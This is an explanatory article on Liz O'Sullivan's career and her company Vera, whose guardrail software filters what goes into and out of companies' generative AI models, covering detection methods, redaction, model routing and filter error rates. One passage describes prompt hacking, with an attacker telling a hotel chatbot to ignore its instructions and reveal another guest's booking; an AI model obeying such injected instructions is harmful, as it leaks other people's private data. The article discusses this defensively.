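# Liz O'Sullivan's company Vera and guardrails for generative AI

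## Who is Liz O'Sullivan, and what led to Vera?

Liz O'Sullivan is the chief executive of Vera, and Justin Norman is its chief technology officer. The company's software sits between an organisation and the generative AI models it uses, and enforces the organisation's own rules on what goes into and comes out of those models.

Many of those models are large language models (LLMs), which have learned from large amounts of text to write replies to requests. An LLM composes each reply afresh, so a company can't review every possible answer before giving the model to its staff or customers. The developer will usually have trained the model to refuse some requests, but a hospital or a bank may want different limits. A guardrail is software outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs and blocks, edits or redirects what breaks a rule, without changing the model itself. For example, if an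 employee pastes a customer's account number into a chat window, a guardrail can remove the number before the message reaches the model.

### Clarifai and the labels from India

O'Sullivan studied philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and planned to go into bioethics, but gave up the plan because of organic chemistry, she told Aatresh and Hoffer in *Artificial Intelligence's Past, Present, and Future*, an interview for the Harvard Political Review. She went to work for AI start-ups in New York instead, and in early 2017 joined Clarifai, which sold image recognition that websites used to find nudity and doctors used to spot disease. She told Angwin (2021) that her team gathered pictures, sent them to annotators around the world to label, and tried to train models on them with as little discriminatory bias as possible.

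One batch of pictures was for content moderation. A moderation model like this is a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. It learns from many labeled pictures which visual features tend to go with each label, rather than from a written definition of "indecent". Clarifai expected the annotators to label this batch with film ratings such as G and PG. They did, but they rated fully clothed same-sex couples holding hands or kissing as X. The annotators were in India, where homosexuality was illegal at the time. O'Sullivan told Aatresh and Hoffer that cultural difference "was a blind spot".

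A model trained on those labels would have classified a picture of two men holding hands as pornography, and a website in another country that bought the model would have hidden its users' photographs under a rule that nobody at either company had chosen. Ordinary testing might well have missed the problem. Developers commonly test a classifier on a held-back portion of the same labelled pictures, so the model would have scored well for agreeing with the annotators. O'Sullivan concluded that you have to be very careful about what you show a computer. The story is an anecdote she says she always tells, and she doesn't mention how many pictures had the wrong rating or whether any finished model learned from them. But however many there were, labelling can build somebody's standard of decency into a moderation system whether or not the company that runs it has written one down.

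Unlike bad labels, other failures at Clarifai had no cause that anyone could track down. O'Sullivan told Angwin that when her team asked the developers why a model had mistaken a baby for a bicycle, no one could ever answer.

### The resignation

Shortly after O'Sullivan arrived, Clarifai won a government contract, and the staff assigned to it moved into a windowless room with covered glass doors. The work was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017 and whose first task was computer vision for drones in the campaign against ISIS. KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, a report from NPR, gives two accounts of what the staff knew. Matt Zeiler, Clarifai's founder and chief executive, said that everyone working directly on the project had a briefing before writing any code. An anonymous employee from the project said that many people in the room were not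 entirely clear what the technology was for.

On the night of 16 January 2019, O'Sullivan sent a letter to Zeiler and the whole staff. Its central question, which UNC Alumni printed in full, was whether Clarifai, or any private company, could know if its object recognition for aerial photographs would end up in drones able to make a lethal decision "without a human in the loop". O'Sullivan also asked Zeiler to sign a public pledge never to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each kill. About a week later, Zeiler told a staff meeting that the technology probably would go into such weapons. O'Sullivan resigned the next day. She explained in Fortune's *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (2019) that the answer had surprised her and that she resigned as a matter of conscience.

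Zeiler did not dispute that account of the meeting. He argued that Clarifai would not build missiles itself, that countries such as China were already developing autonomous weapons, and that better image recognition would save lives. He told NPR that soldiers would be safer and that more accurate weapons would kill fewer civilians. In many cases, he said, the target might be an empty weapons cache, or a bridge whose loss would slow an enemy down.

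So the two of them agreed on the forecast but disagreed about whether accuracy settled the matter. O'Sullivan told Angwin that she had never seen evidence that computers identify human qualities better than people do, that the drone pictures were small and very low-resolution, and that a swarm of a thousand drones would multiply any remaining errors. She also argues more broadly that cheap autonomous drones make it easier to go to war, though she admits this is hard to prove with numbers.

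The letter's question about knowledge is the part most relevant to her later companies. In the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), O'Sullivan wrote that Project Maven might only be counting things, as the Pentagon claimed, or might be a targeting system, and that a tech worker had no way to tell. A general-purpose recognition model works the same way in either case, so any limits on its use have to be applied where it is used. O'Sullivan had no say over that at Clarifai.

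### Arthur and Parity

O'Sullivan told the Nobel Women's Initiative in *I was ready to risk it all* that she had expected the resignation to end her career in technology. She campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons and became the first staff member of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York nonprofit. She also co-founded Arthur in 2019. According to an article that Grace (2021) quoted in *AI Ethics*, the company focused on explaining models' decisions and reducing their bias.

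Arthur's software monitored models that were already in use. A model stops learning when its training ends, but the conditions it is used in can change. A lender's applicants in a recession, for example, may look quite unlike the ones the model learned from. As O'Sullivan put it to Aatresh and Hoffer, someone has to keep checking that the world has not changed while the algorithm stayed the same. Arthur sold this monitoring to firms in finance, insurance, health care and other industries. In her interview with UNC Alumni, given while she was at Arthur and before Vera, O'Sullivan said AI needed "limits and controls" and that most companies were releasing it with their fingers crossed. One of her examples was an automated system in Michigan that had falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud. Monitoring might have caught a failure like that early, but only after the first accusations had gone out.

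O'Sullivan's next company was Parity, which Rumman Chowdhury founded in November 2020. Chowdhury had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture and had found that auditing a single model could take months, partly because a client's data scientists, lawyers and executives did not understand one another. Her tool aimed to cut that to a few weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Worried About Your Firm's AI Ethics?* (2021). It first helped a client decide what the audit was for, such as bias or legal compliance, and then recommended what to do. Two months after Parity's founding, Twitter hired Chowdhury's team. Parity then "re-incorporated with new leadership", in the words of Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021), and O'Sullivan became chief executive.

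Computer Weekly's *Parity AI talks about auditing recruitment algorithms for bias* gives the fullest description of Parity's work under O'Sullivan. It covers an audit that Parity finished in November 2022 for Beamery, a company that sells AI hiring tools. The auditors first asked whether AI suited the task at all. Some prospective clients had all their measurements in order but, in O'Sullivan's view, wanted something AI could not or should not do. The auditors then interviewed the system's builders, its users and the people it affected. After that, they examined the model, looking at how Beamery had collected the data and whether any feature might act as a proxy for race, gender, disability or age. They measured each feature against protected groups to find unexpected correlations, and checked whether the training and test data were balanced. Finally, they checked what the live system predicted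 about real candidates. Parity therefore examined models in use as well, but only at a particular time, and O'Sullivan called an audit a snapshot that companies must repeat.

Measurements of bias could also be unreliable. In *Feedback on Draft NIST Special Publication 1270*, a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), O'Sullivan (2021) pointed out that companies often lack records of the race or gender of the people in their data and have to guess them from surnames and census figures. These guesses can be so inaccurate that a model appears to favour a minority it actually disadvantages.

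The same letter says that when a bank approves a model, the team that built it reviews it first, then a separate risk department, then the auditors. A model that fails any of these reviews goes back to be rebuilt, which can add many months. This process is the background to a phrase O'Sullivan used with Aatresh and Hoffer while running Parity, "a brick wall between models and production". Companies had models that worked in the laboratory, but most were too scared to put them into use because they could not predict, or thought they could not predict, how the models would fail. O'Sullivan believed that existing research already made many of the failures predictable. She thought the people who create the risk were not talking to the people who have to manage it, and Parity built its platform with one side for each.

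This seems slightly at odds with her claim at Arthur that most companies were releasing AI and hoping for the best. Both claims may have been true of different companies, since banks answer to regulators and many start-ups do not. She gave no figures for either claim, and both times she was selling a product to address the problem she described. Chowdhury's experience at Accenture supports the claim about slow audits, though Chowdhury also had a product to sell.

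### Did Parity become Vera?

Parity probably became Vera, but nobody says so outright. According to a notice for a talk in the University of Washington's *Responsible AI Systems & Experiences (RAISE)* (2021) series, O'Sullivan left Arthur in May 2021 "to take over" Parity. She has since said that she left Arthur that month to co-found Vera. Between those two accounts, her title in public documents changed only once. She was chief executive of Parity in the letter to NIST in September 2021, and still held that title when Computer Weekly reported on the Beamery audit in late 2022. By 24 April 2023 she was chief executive of Vera, according to the list of signatories at the head of *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023).

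Early descriptions of the two businesses also match. Angwin introduced Parity in 2021 as a platform that automates "model risk and algorithmic governance". On the Vera blog page that lists O'Sullivan's *Goodbye, OpenAI*, the earliest post presents Vera as "an AI governance platform" that helps customers comply with regulations. The post's summary doesn't mention generative AI, but later posts discuss enforcing rules on generative models.

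Some evidence suggests that Vera was separate from Parity. Vera had a co-founder, Norman, whom none of the accounts of Parity mention. In 2023 it raised a pre-seed round, normally the first outside money a company takes, although Parity had investors during Chowdhury's time there. O'Sullivan's biography on Vera's site also leaves out Parity. These facts fit either a new legal company that carried on Parity's business or a simple change of name followed by a change of product. The name Vera came into use sometime between the Beamery audit and April 2023, in the months just after ChatGPT's release.

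### Norman, and the advisory committee

Norman came from the side of the industry that builds and runs models. Vera lists his last industry post as vice president for data science, analytics and data products at Yelp. Before that, he was director of research at Cloudera Fast Forward Labs and head of applied machine learning at Fitbit. He had also been a Marine Corps officer and an engineer at Booz Allen Hamilton, a large defence contractor, so he was a slightly surprising partner for O'Sullivan, who had resigned over a Pentagon contract. His doctoral work at the University of California, Berkeley, was on the robustness and evaluation of AI, according to VentureBeat's *Vera AI launches 'AI Gateway' to help companies safely scale AI*. A robust model keeps working when its inputs differ from those it was trained on.

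In Vera's *Announcing*, O'Sullivan traces the company's founding to her and Norman's early jobs. She had thought AI was magic, but learned otherwise when her team was building and labelling datasets. Norman, then a Marine officer, learned the same while "doing math on a whiteboard". Both had watched "crazy, unpredictable things" go wrong. She wrote that companies had since published statements of AI principles, and that it was time to put those principles into practice.

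In 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed O'Sullivan to the first National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Its 27 members serve three-year terms and advise the President on matters such as American competitiveness in AI, the state of the science and the effects on work, but they have no power to regulate. The other members included people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, as well as academics and a trade union representative. The department listed O'Sullivan under Parity, and the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (2024) later listed her under Vera.

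The appointment seems to have influenced her thinking more than it influenced any rules. In Vera's *A Letter From Our CEO*, O'Sullivan wrote that working within government had changed her, and that it was "far too easy to criticize AI from afar". Even sound standards and tools would go unused if they were too expensive, slow or manual to apply. An audit that begins with weeks of interviews can be criticized on those grounds. Vera instead had software check each request as it came in.

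## How did Vera turn a company's rules into enforced limits?

Vera's software scanned an employee's question before sending it to a model and scanned the model's answer before passing it back, according to FinSMEs (2023), a news site that covers start-up funding. Both scans applied the customer's policy, a set of automated checks based on the organisation's written rules for what its AI systems may receive and say.

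In an invented example, a hotel chain gives its staff access to LLMs through Vera. An employee pastes in a guest's complaint about being charged twice for one night and asks for a short summary, without noticing that the guest included her full card number to help the hotel find the payments. The hotel's policy forbids sending payment details to outside companies. Vera published only an outline of its methods, so this example's finer details are based on how guardrails usually work.

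### Setting the policy

A person can understand the hotel's rule as written, but before software can enforce it, somebody has to decide whether "payment details" includes the last four digits of a card, whether the rule covers answers as well as questions, and what the software should do when it finds a match. O'Sullivan introduced a blog post, *How To Customize Your Company's LLMs*, with this problem of translating policies into actions. Her example was a "one-click" policy that Vera had built, so customers could apparently start from a ready-made policy. By October 2024 Vera also had a dashboard for adjusting content moderation in detail, shown in a screenshot that VentureBeat published. Norman told VentureBeat that customers should be able to set the threshold for when a system responds, without relying on another company's decision.

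The same policy then covered every model the customer used, on any cloud, whether it came from a vendor such as OpenAI or from the customer's own team. In a letter, Vera's chief executive presents this as a way to avoid tying a company's future to one AI strategy. The hotel can change models without rewriting its rule about cards. The input checks work the same way for every model because they run before the model receives the request. The output checks are also the same, but a model that breaks the rules more often will have more of its answers blocked.

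Vera's product page described two ways to use the software. A company building its own chatbot could put the filters inside it through Vera's application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The other way was a managed chat window, which the hotel employee is using. It was more like ChatGPT, but offered only the commercial, open-source or custom-built models that the customer had approved.

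Either way, the policy only applies to requests that go through Vera. An employee who pastes the complaint into a personal ChatGPT account avoids both scans, so the approved tool has to be pleasant enough that people choose to use it. O'Sullivan seems to have had a problem like this in mind when she called the platform a "gummy vitamin". Vera deliberately paired its protections with features that saved money and made the software easy to use.

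### What the software looked for

Much of the first scan searched for information that should not leave the company. FinSMEs lists personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and account numbers. It also lists health information, passwords, intellectual property and API keys, the codes that let a program access an online service.

The scan also looked for requests that the model shouldn't act on. Some were attempts to manipulate the model, which O'Sullivan called "prompt hacking" in an interview with AlleyWatch, a New York start-up publication. For example, an attacker might tell a hotel's chatbot to ignore its instructions and reveal another guest's booking. Other requests were for what FinSMEs calls "off-policy tasks", meaning jobs or topics that the customer had ruled out. Hartley's *Vera-fy with AI*, the notes to a podcast from one of Vera's investors, also mentions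 "internal threats", which probably means employees who misuse a model on purpose.

None of these accounts includes an example of a forbidden topic, but Nvidia gave one when it released a similar tool in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that a company could build a chatbot to answer employees' human resources questions but bar it from discussing confidential figures, such as how many employees had taken parental leave.

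Finding a card number is a very different task from recognising a question about parental leave. Vera said it used "a blend of deterministic, probabilistic, and agent-based techniques". It didn't say which technique handled which risk or what order they ran in, so the explanations below are general.

A deterministic check is a fixed rule that always gives the same result for the same text. To find the guest's card number, the software could look for 16 digits in a row, ignoring spaces, and then apply the Luhn test, a checksum that card issuers build into their numbers. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. If the number is valid, the total is a multiple of ten. In the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the 4 doubles to 8 and seven of the 1s double to 2 each, which adds up to 22. The other eight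 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes.

This check is fast and takes little computing power, and anyone can see afterwards why it found a match. But one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes, so the software could mistake a long booking reference for a card. That would be a false positive, an acceptable request or answer that a guardrail blocks. The check would also miss a card number that the guest had written in words, or one with a single mistyped digit. Fixed rules are even worse at recognising topics, because people can ask about the same thing in many different ways. Vera advertised moderation that "goes beyond a blocklist", though customers could still ban particular keywords from answers.

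The probabilistic techniques likely include classifiers. A classifier might score the complaint 0.7 for health information, and the software would act if the customer had set the threshold at 0.6 but not at 0.8. A classifier could catch a sentence like "I have been on dialysis since March", which has no fixed pattern and may contain none of the listed words. A lower threshold catches more of these sentences but produces more false positives.

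A hotel can decide how strict to be about toxic speech, but not what the classifier counts as toxic. That depends on the labels used to train it, as with the film ratings at Clarifai, and Vera didn't say whose labels it used. Norman's promise that customers could set their own standards is therefore only partly true when someone else has trained the classifier.

Vera didn't define "agent-based" either. The term usually refers to an LLM that follows instructions and can take several steps, such as looking up the relevant rule before judging the text. An LLM could recognize that "roughly how many of us are off with newborns?" is the forbidden question about parental leave. But it is slower and more expensive than the other techniques, and may judge the same text differently a second time. The text it inspects can also contain instructions meant to fool it.

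Designers can limit the delay by running slow checks only on risky requests. *AI in practice*, a podcast from the AI governance company Monitaur, describes a design that scores each query for risk and sends sensitive ones down a "slow path". The same discussion questions the value of LLM-based methods when other techniques can achieve the same results. The Luhn test is one such technique, and it is hard to improve on for card numbers written in ordinary digits.

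### Block, redact or transform

O'Sullivan told AlleyWatch that once the software had found a problem, it could "block, redact, or transform" the request. Blocking stops the whole request, while redacting removes the offending part and lets the rest through. She didn't explain what transforming involved, but in similar software it usually means replacing the sensitive part with a harmless substitute.

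Redaction suits the hotel's complaint. The software replaces the 16 digits with the words "card number", and the model can still write a good summary because the digits are irrelevant to the guest's grievance. Names can be harder to redact. If the guest was travelling with a colleague and compares their two bills, removing both names could prevent the model from matching each person to the amount they paid. Substitutes such as "Guest A" and "Guest B" would keep them distinct. If the employee had asked for help charging the card again without permission, nothing harmless would be left to send after redaction, so the software should block the request.

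### Choosing a model

The redacted complaint now needs a model to summarise it. Model routing means automatically choosing which of several models answers a request, based on cost, speed, quality or risk. Vera seems to have added it after the first version of the product. Descriptions from its October 2023 funding round don't mention routing, and Vera's blog lists *Introducing: Vera Model Router* as newer than its post on President Biden's executive order on AI, which was signed at the end of that month. O'Sullivan wrote that the router could control costs, reduce delays or mitigate risks. She later called it "policy-aware", but Vera didn't publish how it chose between models.

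A later open-source program, vLLM Semantic Router, gives an idea of the usual approach. vLLM (2026) released the first major version in January 2026. It chooses a model for each request and also filters for PII and attempts to get around a model's safety training. In an example from Red Hat (2026), the program sends "What is the capital of France?" to a free local model and a request for a mathematical proof to an expensive commercial one.

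Routing can also enforce rules. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) describes sending sensitive subjects to stricter models or stronger review, and keeping private requests on local machines. Red Hat's *Intelligent inference request routing for large language models* also cites keeping PII away from public models as a reason to route requests.

"Policy-aware" presumably means that the policy rules out some models and the router then picks the cheapest or fastest suitable one from the rest. The redacted complaint is short and easy, so a cheap model will do. But suppose the employee needed the card number, perhaps to match the complaint with two payments. The router could then send the whole complaint to a model on the hotel's own computers, where the rule about outside companies wouldn't apply. This only works if the software detects the card number. Otherwise, the router may well send the number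 to the cheapest outside model.

### Checking the answer

According to FinSMEs, the second scan was supposed to keep answers free of toxic or biased speech, "off-brand content" and keywords that the customer had chosen. What counts as off-brand depends on the customer, and sometimes on the reader. Suppose the model writes, "The hotel wrongly charged the guest twice and owes her a refund." The hotel might not want a public chatbot to admit fault. But if an employee needs a frank summary of the complaint, blocking that sentence would be a false positive. Vera's product page refers to "custom company policies" in the plural, so customers could perhaps have different rules for public and internal use, even though the company promoted a single policy.

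Neither FinSMEs' list nor O'Sullivan's description to AlleyWatch includes a check for false statements. If the summary falsely said the hotel had charged the guest three times, it would probably pass, because it would contain nothing toxic and no banned keyword. Nvidia's tool did offer a fact-checking filter, according to Fortune. Such a filter needs a reliable source to compare the answer with. The original complaint would work for a summary, but for many questions no such document is available.

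Vera also said its policies applied to images and video, but didn't explain how. A rule that only checks text, for instance, would miss a card number in a photograph of a receipt unless other software extracted the digits first.

### Leaving OpenAI's models

Vera itself used LLMs to run its platform. In the summary of her post *Goodbye, OpenAI*, O'Sullivan wrote that the first version used OpenAI's GPT models for part of its pipeline, and that as of the previous week Vera had "fully transitioned to open source models". The undated summary comes after her letter on the company's blog. It doesn't explain the change beyond a hint that "it has nothing to do with ethics".

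Cost, speed and dependence on a single vendor are plausible reasons, since O'Sullivan discussed all three in the letter. *Running open LLM models* (2025), by the civic technology charity mySociety, similarly warns that the provider of a closed model may change its prices or withdraw a model that an organisation depends on.

Privacy might have been another reason. If the GPT models checked any inputs, Vera had to send some customers' text to OpenAI before deciding whether it was safe to send to an outside company. Vera could avoid that by running open-source models on its own servers. However, O'Sullivan doesn't say in her summary which part of the pipeline had used GPT models, so this may never have been a problem.

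The change concerned Vera's own software, and the product page still offers customers access to commercial models. Many customers probably wanted that access, since Goldman (2024), in *Open-source AI is booming, but OpenAI’s GPT-4 is still the big winner*, reported that corporate customers still favoured GPT-4 that April.

### Records of requests and decisions

An audit trail is a record of requests, answers and decisions that someone can inspect later. Vera's product page, funding announcement and chief executive's letter don't mention one, and neither does VentureBeat's report on the October 2024 launch.

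This is a little surprising, because by then Vera called its product an AI gateway. An AI gateway is a service that all requests to AI models pass through, so that an organisation can handle rules, costs and records in one place. In *What is an AI gateway?*, IBM writer Chrystal China lists detailed logs of prompts and answers among the usual features, and gives compliance audits as one use for those logs.

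Vera may have kept logs without advertising them. It charged by the call, so it must have counted calls, but billing didn't require it to store their text. Customers had good reason to want fuller records. In August 2023 the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) warned employers that they might be unable to produce a full audit trail of prompts and outputs if a lawsuit or investigation required it. A service that already scans every prompt and answer could easily keep those records.

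With such records, the hotel could check how often the software had mistaken booking references for card numbers and show a regulator what had gone to an outside model. But a log of the original complaint would contain the guest's card number, so the hotel would need to store the redacted version or protect the log as carefully as its payment records.

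## Why did O'Sullivan say companies need their own limits, and does the evidence agree?

In Vera's funding announcement, O'Sullivan argued that companies should put their AI principles into practice because people kept discovering new and surprising properties in generative models. She was referring to promises to release only models that did more good than harm.

A principle like "we protect our guests' privacy" won't stop a hotel employee from pasting a card number into an AI tool. Runtime's *Why security pros are wary — and excited*, from around May 2023, reported that Samsung had just banned generative AI tools, supposedly temporarily, after sensitive data leaked to ChatGPT. Boaz Gelbord, chief security officer at the internet company Akamai, told Runtime that companies had no real forensic tools for data that leaked this way, which is a good reason to check requests before they leave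 the company.

The same article shows that a company could do this without Vera. Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software, had licensed OpenAI's product and built its own controls to keep answers within bounds. Royal Hansen, a vice president for security engineering at Google, thought that a company with no policies on storing and sharing data had bigger problems than LLMs. If every receptionist at the hotel can look up full card numbers, a filter on the chat window blocks only one of many ways those numbers could leak.

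### Tasks too sensitive for an LLM

O'Sullivan told Runtime there was "really strong evidence" against using LLMs, especially the commercial ones of the time, for "extremely sensitive tasks" such as financial, legal and possibly medical advice. She didn't say what the evidence was, but she had described the underlying problem in *The Conversation About AI is Off the Rails*, a Vera post from around the time Microsoft was adding ChatGPT's technology to Bing. An LLM predicts which words should come next, so it can invent a plausible paper or organisation to back up a claim. Someone who needs legal advice would usually struggle to notice that a cited case doesn't exist.

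She also told Runtime that this "may change in the future", and it has. The best models of late 2026 are far better at medical and legal questions than the ones she was describing, and many products now look up sources before answering. Her warning was reasonable in 2023 but doesn't describe current models well.

She has another argument that doesn't depend on models being inaccurate. While still at Parity, she told Aatresh and Hoffer that high-risk AI should never run on its own, because people trust the impartiality of machines too much. Better models may even make this problem worse, since a doctor who has seen a model get 99 cases right will probably check the hundredth less carefully.

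Neither argument clearly supports buying Vera's software. Removing card numbers and insults doesn't make legal advice correct, though a customer could ban the topic. A clinic that barred questions about drug doses in 2023 would have avoided some invented answers, but if it never revisited the rule, it might mostly be blocking good answers by 2026. A rule like this would need to change quickly, and Hartley's podcast notes list "the need for evolving policies" among the subjects O'Sullivan discussed.

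### Who sets the bar?

Norman argued that companies need custom limits because they shouldn't have to accept another company's decisions. O'Sullivan supported this argument when she told Runtime that it was "a fallacy" to think any team could match the multibillion-dollar companies that train models at scale. If she was right, nearly every business will use a model that another company trained and whose refusals that company chose, so any limits of its own will have to sit outside the model.

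A guardrail can add to a model's restrictions but can't remove them. If a hospital's poisons unit asks how much of a common painkiller is fatal and the model refuses to answer, changing the guardrail's settings won't help, and the hospital needs a different model. The independence Norman wanted therefore depended on Vera's choice of models at least as much as on its filters.

Shortly after ChatGPT's release, in *Whose “Human Values” Will AI Express?*, Cambo and O'Sullivan also asked whether the companies making AI products should draw the line, or the communities with the most to lose. They accused OpenAI of settling its model's values "dictatorially" and putting commercial opportunity ahead of the public good. They described how researchers had drawn racist and sexist answers out of ChatGPT, while one Twitter user offered to "pay extra for a non-woke version". They predicted that once OpenAI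 started charging for access, it would put paying customers' wishes first.

But Vera's product was designed to put paying customers' wishes first. It moved the decision about limits from one AI company to many of that company's customers, which addressed the complaint about a single standard for everyone. It gave no say to the hotel's guests, or to the staff whose questions the filter read. O'Sullivan had told Aatresh and Hoffer that companies ignoring such people were being "lazy". A customer could consult guests and staff before writing its policy, but the software didn't require it.

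O'Sullivan's work on the national advisory committee suggests how she might reconcile these positions. In September 2023 a working group that she co-chaired considered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Private companies and government agencies that use AI have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but the working group argued that agencies must protect civil rights when they do so. The framework also advises stopping a system while its risks are unacceptable.

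The statement included a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the full committee. The committee's own document list (NAIAC, 2025) shows a formal recommendation with the same title from October 2023.

The working group was writing about government, but a similar arrangement could apply to business, with the law setting a minimum and each company adding its own limits. A bank could decide how much slang to allow from its chatbot, but not how much racial discrimination to allow in lending, which US law already forbids. On this view, custom policies are useful for the many decisions the law leaves open, but they don't replace the law.

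### How often would a filter be wrong?

O'Sullivan warned Aatresh and Hoffer that the tricky part was working out which tools provide safety and which are only said to. The warning applies to Vera too, because her letter, the funding announcement and VentureBeat's report on the 2024 launch give no error rates. Without those rates, it is hard to say whether a customer's limits worked as the customer intended.

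Suppose a company sends 50,000 requests a month and 1% of them break its rules. Its filter catches 95% of the bad requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. The filter therefore stops 475 of the 500 bad requests and misses 25, but it also blocks 990 of the 49,500 good ones. About two thirds of the 1,465 requests it blocks are blocked by mistake.

The reason is that good requests vastly outnumber bad ones. If $p$ is the share of requests that break the rules, $c$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of good requests it wrongly blocks, then the proportion of blocks that are mistakes is

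$$\frac{f(1-p)}{cp + f(1-p)}$$

The same filter can look excellent or useless depending on $p$:

| Requests that break the rules | Bad requests stopped | Good requests blocked | Blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 48 | 999 | 95% |
| 1% | 475 | 990 | 68% |
| 10% | 4,750 | 900 | 16% |

A vendor that tests its filter on a collection where half the examples are bad will get a flattering result. In an ordinary office, where most people are asking for summaries and spreadsheet formulas, it may be more useful to reduce false positives than to catch a few more violations. In the 1% case, raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% stops another 20 bad requests, while cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 1% spares 495 good ones. (Whether that's a good trade depends on the rule. One leaked patient file could easily matter more than 495 irritated employees.)

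Vera also scanned the answer. If that second scan wrongly blocked 2% as well, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, nearly 4% of good requests would fail, or about 1,960 a month. Many of these mistakes would matter less if the software redacted text instead of blocking it, since an employee may not care that a booking reference has been removed from a complaint. Blocking creates more work. If someone took two minutes to review each of the 1,465 blocks in the original example, the job would take about 49 hours a month.

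An average can also hide which users the mistakes affect. Suppose a fifth of the company's requests are in Portuguese, and the filter wrongly blocks 6% of good requests in Portuguese but only 1% of good requests in other languages. The filter still makes 990 mistakes, an overall rate of 2%, but 594 of them affect Portuguese speakers, who will reasonably conclude that the tool doesn't work. The cause could be training labels that reflect one group's habits, as at Clarifai.

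In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad (2026) makes the related argument that guardrails should be tested as closely as models, in the languages and settings where people will use them. The article describes a session that Mozilla.ai, an AI company linked to the maker of Firefox, ran at a conference on fairness in Montreal, and recommends guardrails that can use tools such as web search. These tools might help a guardrail interpret local references correctly, but they would slow the check.

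Speed matters because an employee waits for every scan. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Red Hat's guardrails with another product, Jev decision models, on safety performance, cost and latency (the delay before a reply). A filter that catches everything but takes ten seconds would probably drive people back to their personal ChatGPT accounts.

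Even with a very good public benchmark, the hotel can't check whether a filter enforces the hotel's own rules, because no public test set includes its booking references or its idea of "off-brand". It would have to collect many examples itself. If it tried 200 acceptable requests and the filter wrongly blocked four, the measured rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Violations are harder to collect. If 1% of requests broke the rules, the hotel would have to read about 10,000 requests to find 100 violations. It could write artificial violations instead, but employees tend to break rules in ways the test writer didn't think of.

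The case for letting each company set its own limits is weakest on testing, because the more a policy differs from everyone else's, the less anyone else's testing can show whether it works.

### Brakes and vitamins

O'Sullivan opened her letter on Vera's blog by citing the racing driver Mario Andretti, who was amazed that so many drivers think brakes are for slowing down. A driver with good brakes can go faster because he can brake later for a corner. She wrote that teams could likewise "move at light speed" once they knew the worst risks were under control.

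Samsung's ban fits the metaphor fairly well, because the company had no way to stop particular data from leaving and so banned the tools altogether. Gelbord thought such bans wouldn't work, and compared them to telling employees not to use a search engine. But one ban doesn't show how many companies a guardrail would have sped up, and a filter with the error rates in the example above would slow some people down every day.

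O'Sullivan's "gummy vitamin" paired protection with savings, apparently because she doubted that safety alone would sell. She told VentureBeat that businesses only want to make money, save money or reduce risk. By that account, some should buy a safety tool just to reduce risk, and Sprinklr's controls look like an example. Her apparent doubt is more convincing as a description of what sells easily than as a rule about what companies will adopt.

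The best figures on whether savings from routing could have paid for the protection come from other companies' software. In trials of its Semantic Router, vLLM (2025) reported about 50% fewer tokens, about 50% lower latency and about 10% higher accuracy, with an accuracy gain above 20% in business and economics. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.

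These savings came from deciding when a model should reason. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, which helps with a difficult calculation but wastes money on a request for the capital of France. According to vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* (2026), the September 2025 release chose between a fast path and a reasoning path, and the project expanded its selection of models the following March. The trial results are therefore evidence that sorting requests by difficulty saves money, but they don't show whether choosing among different companies' models, as Vera advertised, does too. A customer that already left reasoning off for simple work would save less.

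Red Hat comes closer to Vera's case. It says token costs fall, "often by more than 90%", when a router moves most of an AI agent's common requests to a cheaper model. The figure comes from a tutorial and applies to agents that run continuously and send many routine requests, conditions that are about the most favourable for routing.

Vera charged one cent per call when it launched its gateway in October 2024, according to VentureBeat. If each request counted as one call, a customer making 50,000 requests a month would pay $500. If routing cut its model costs by 90%, the customer would break even only if it had been spending at least $556 a month on models, or about 1.1 cents per request. At a 50% saving, the minimum would be $1,000 a month, or 2 cents per request.

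Summarizing the hotel's complaint would cost far less than that. Suppose the complaint is 500 tokens long and the summary is 100, at invented but ordinary prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. The model's work then costs a tenth of a cent and Vera's fee is one cent, so routing the request to a cheaper model could not save enough to cover the fee. For a lawyer who asks an expensive model to go through a 200-page contract, the fee would hardly be noticeable and the savings could be large. Routing could therefore pay for itself with heavy users, while a company with mostly short requests would be paying for protection and should judge Vera on that basis.

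### Regulation, and criticism "from afar"

O'Sullivan thought regulation was still necessary even if companies set their own limits. While at Parity, she told Aatresh and Hoffer that regulation was already "here", and pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers were still debating. In April 2023, by then at Vera, she signed the statement in which Haven and colleagues asked the United States to put civil and human rights above corporate concerns. They wanted Congress to start with a comprehensive privacy law. They also wanted public-interest audits, ways for people to get redress, and new protections for workers whom algorithms hire, monitor and fire.

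A policy in Vera's software provides none of this. If the filter misses a guest's card number, the guest can't enforce the hotel's policy against the hotel, and will probably never learn the policy existed.

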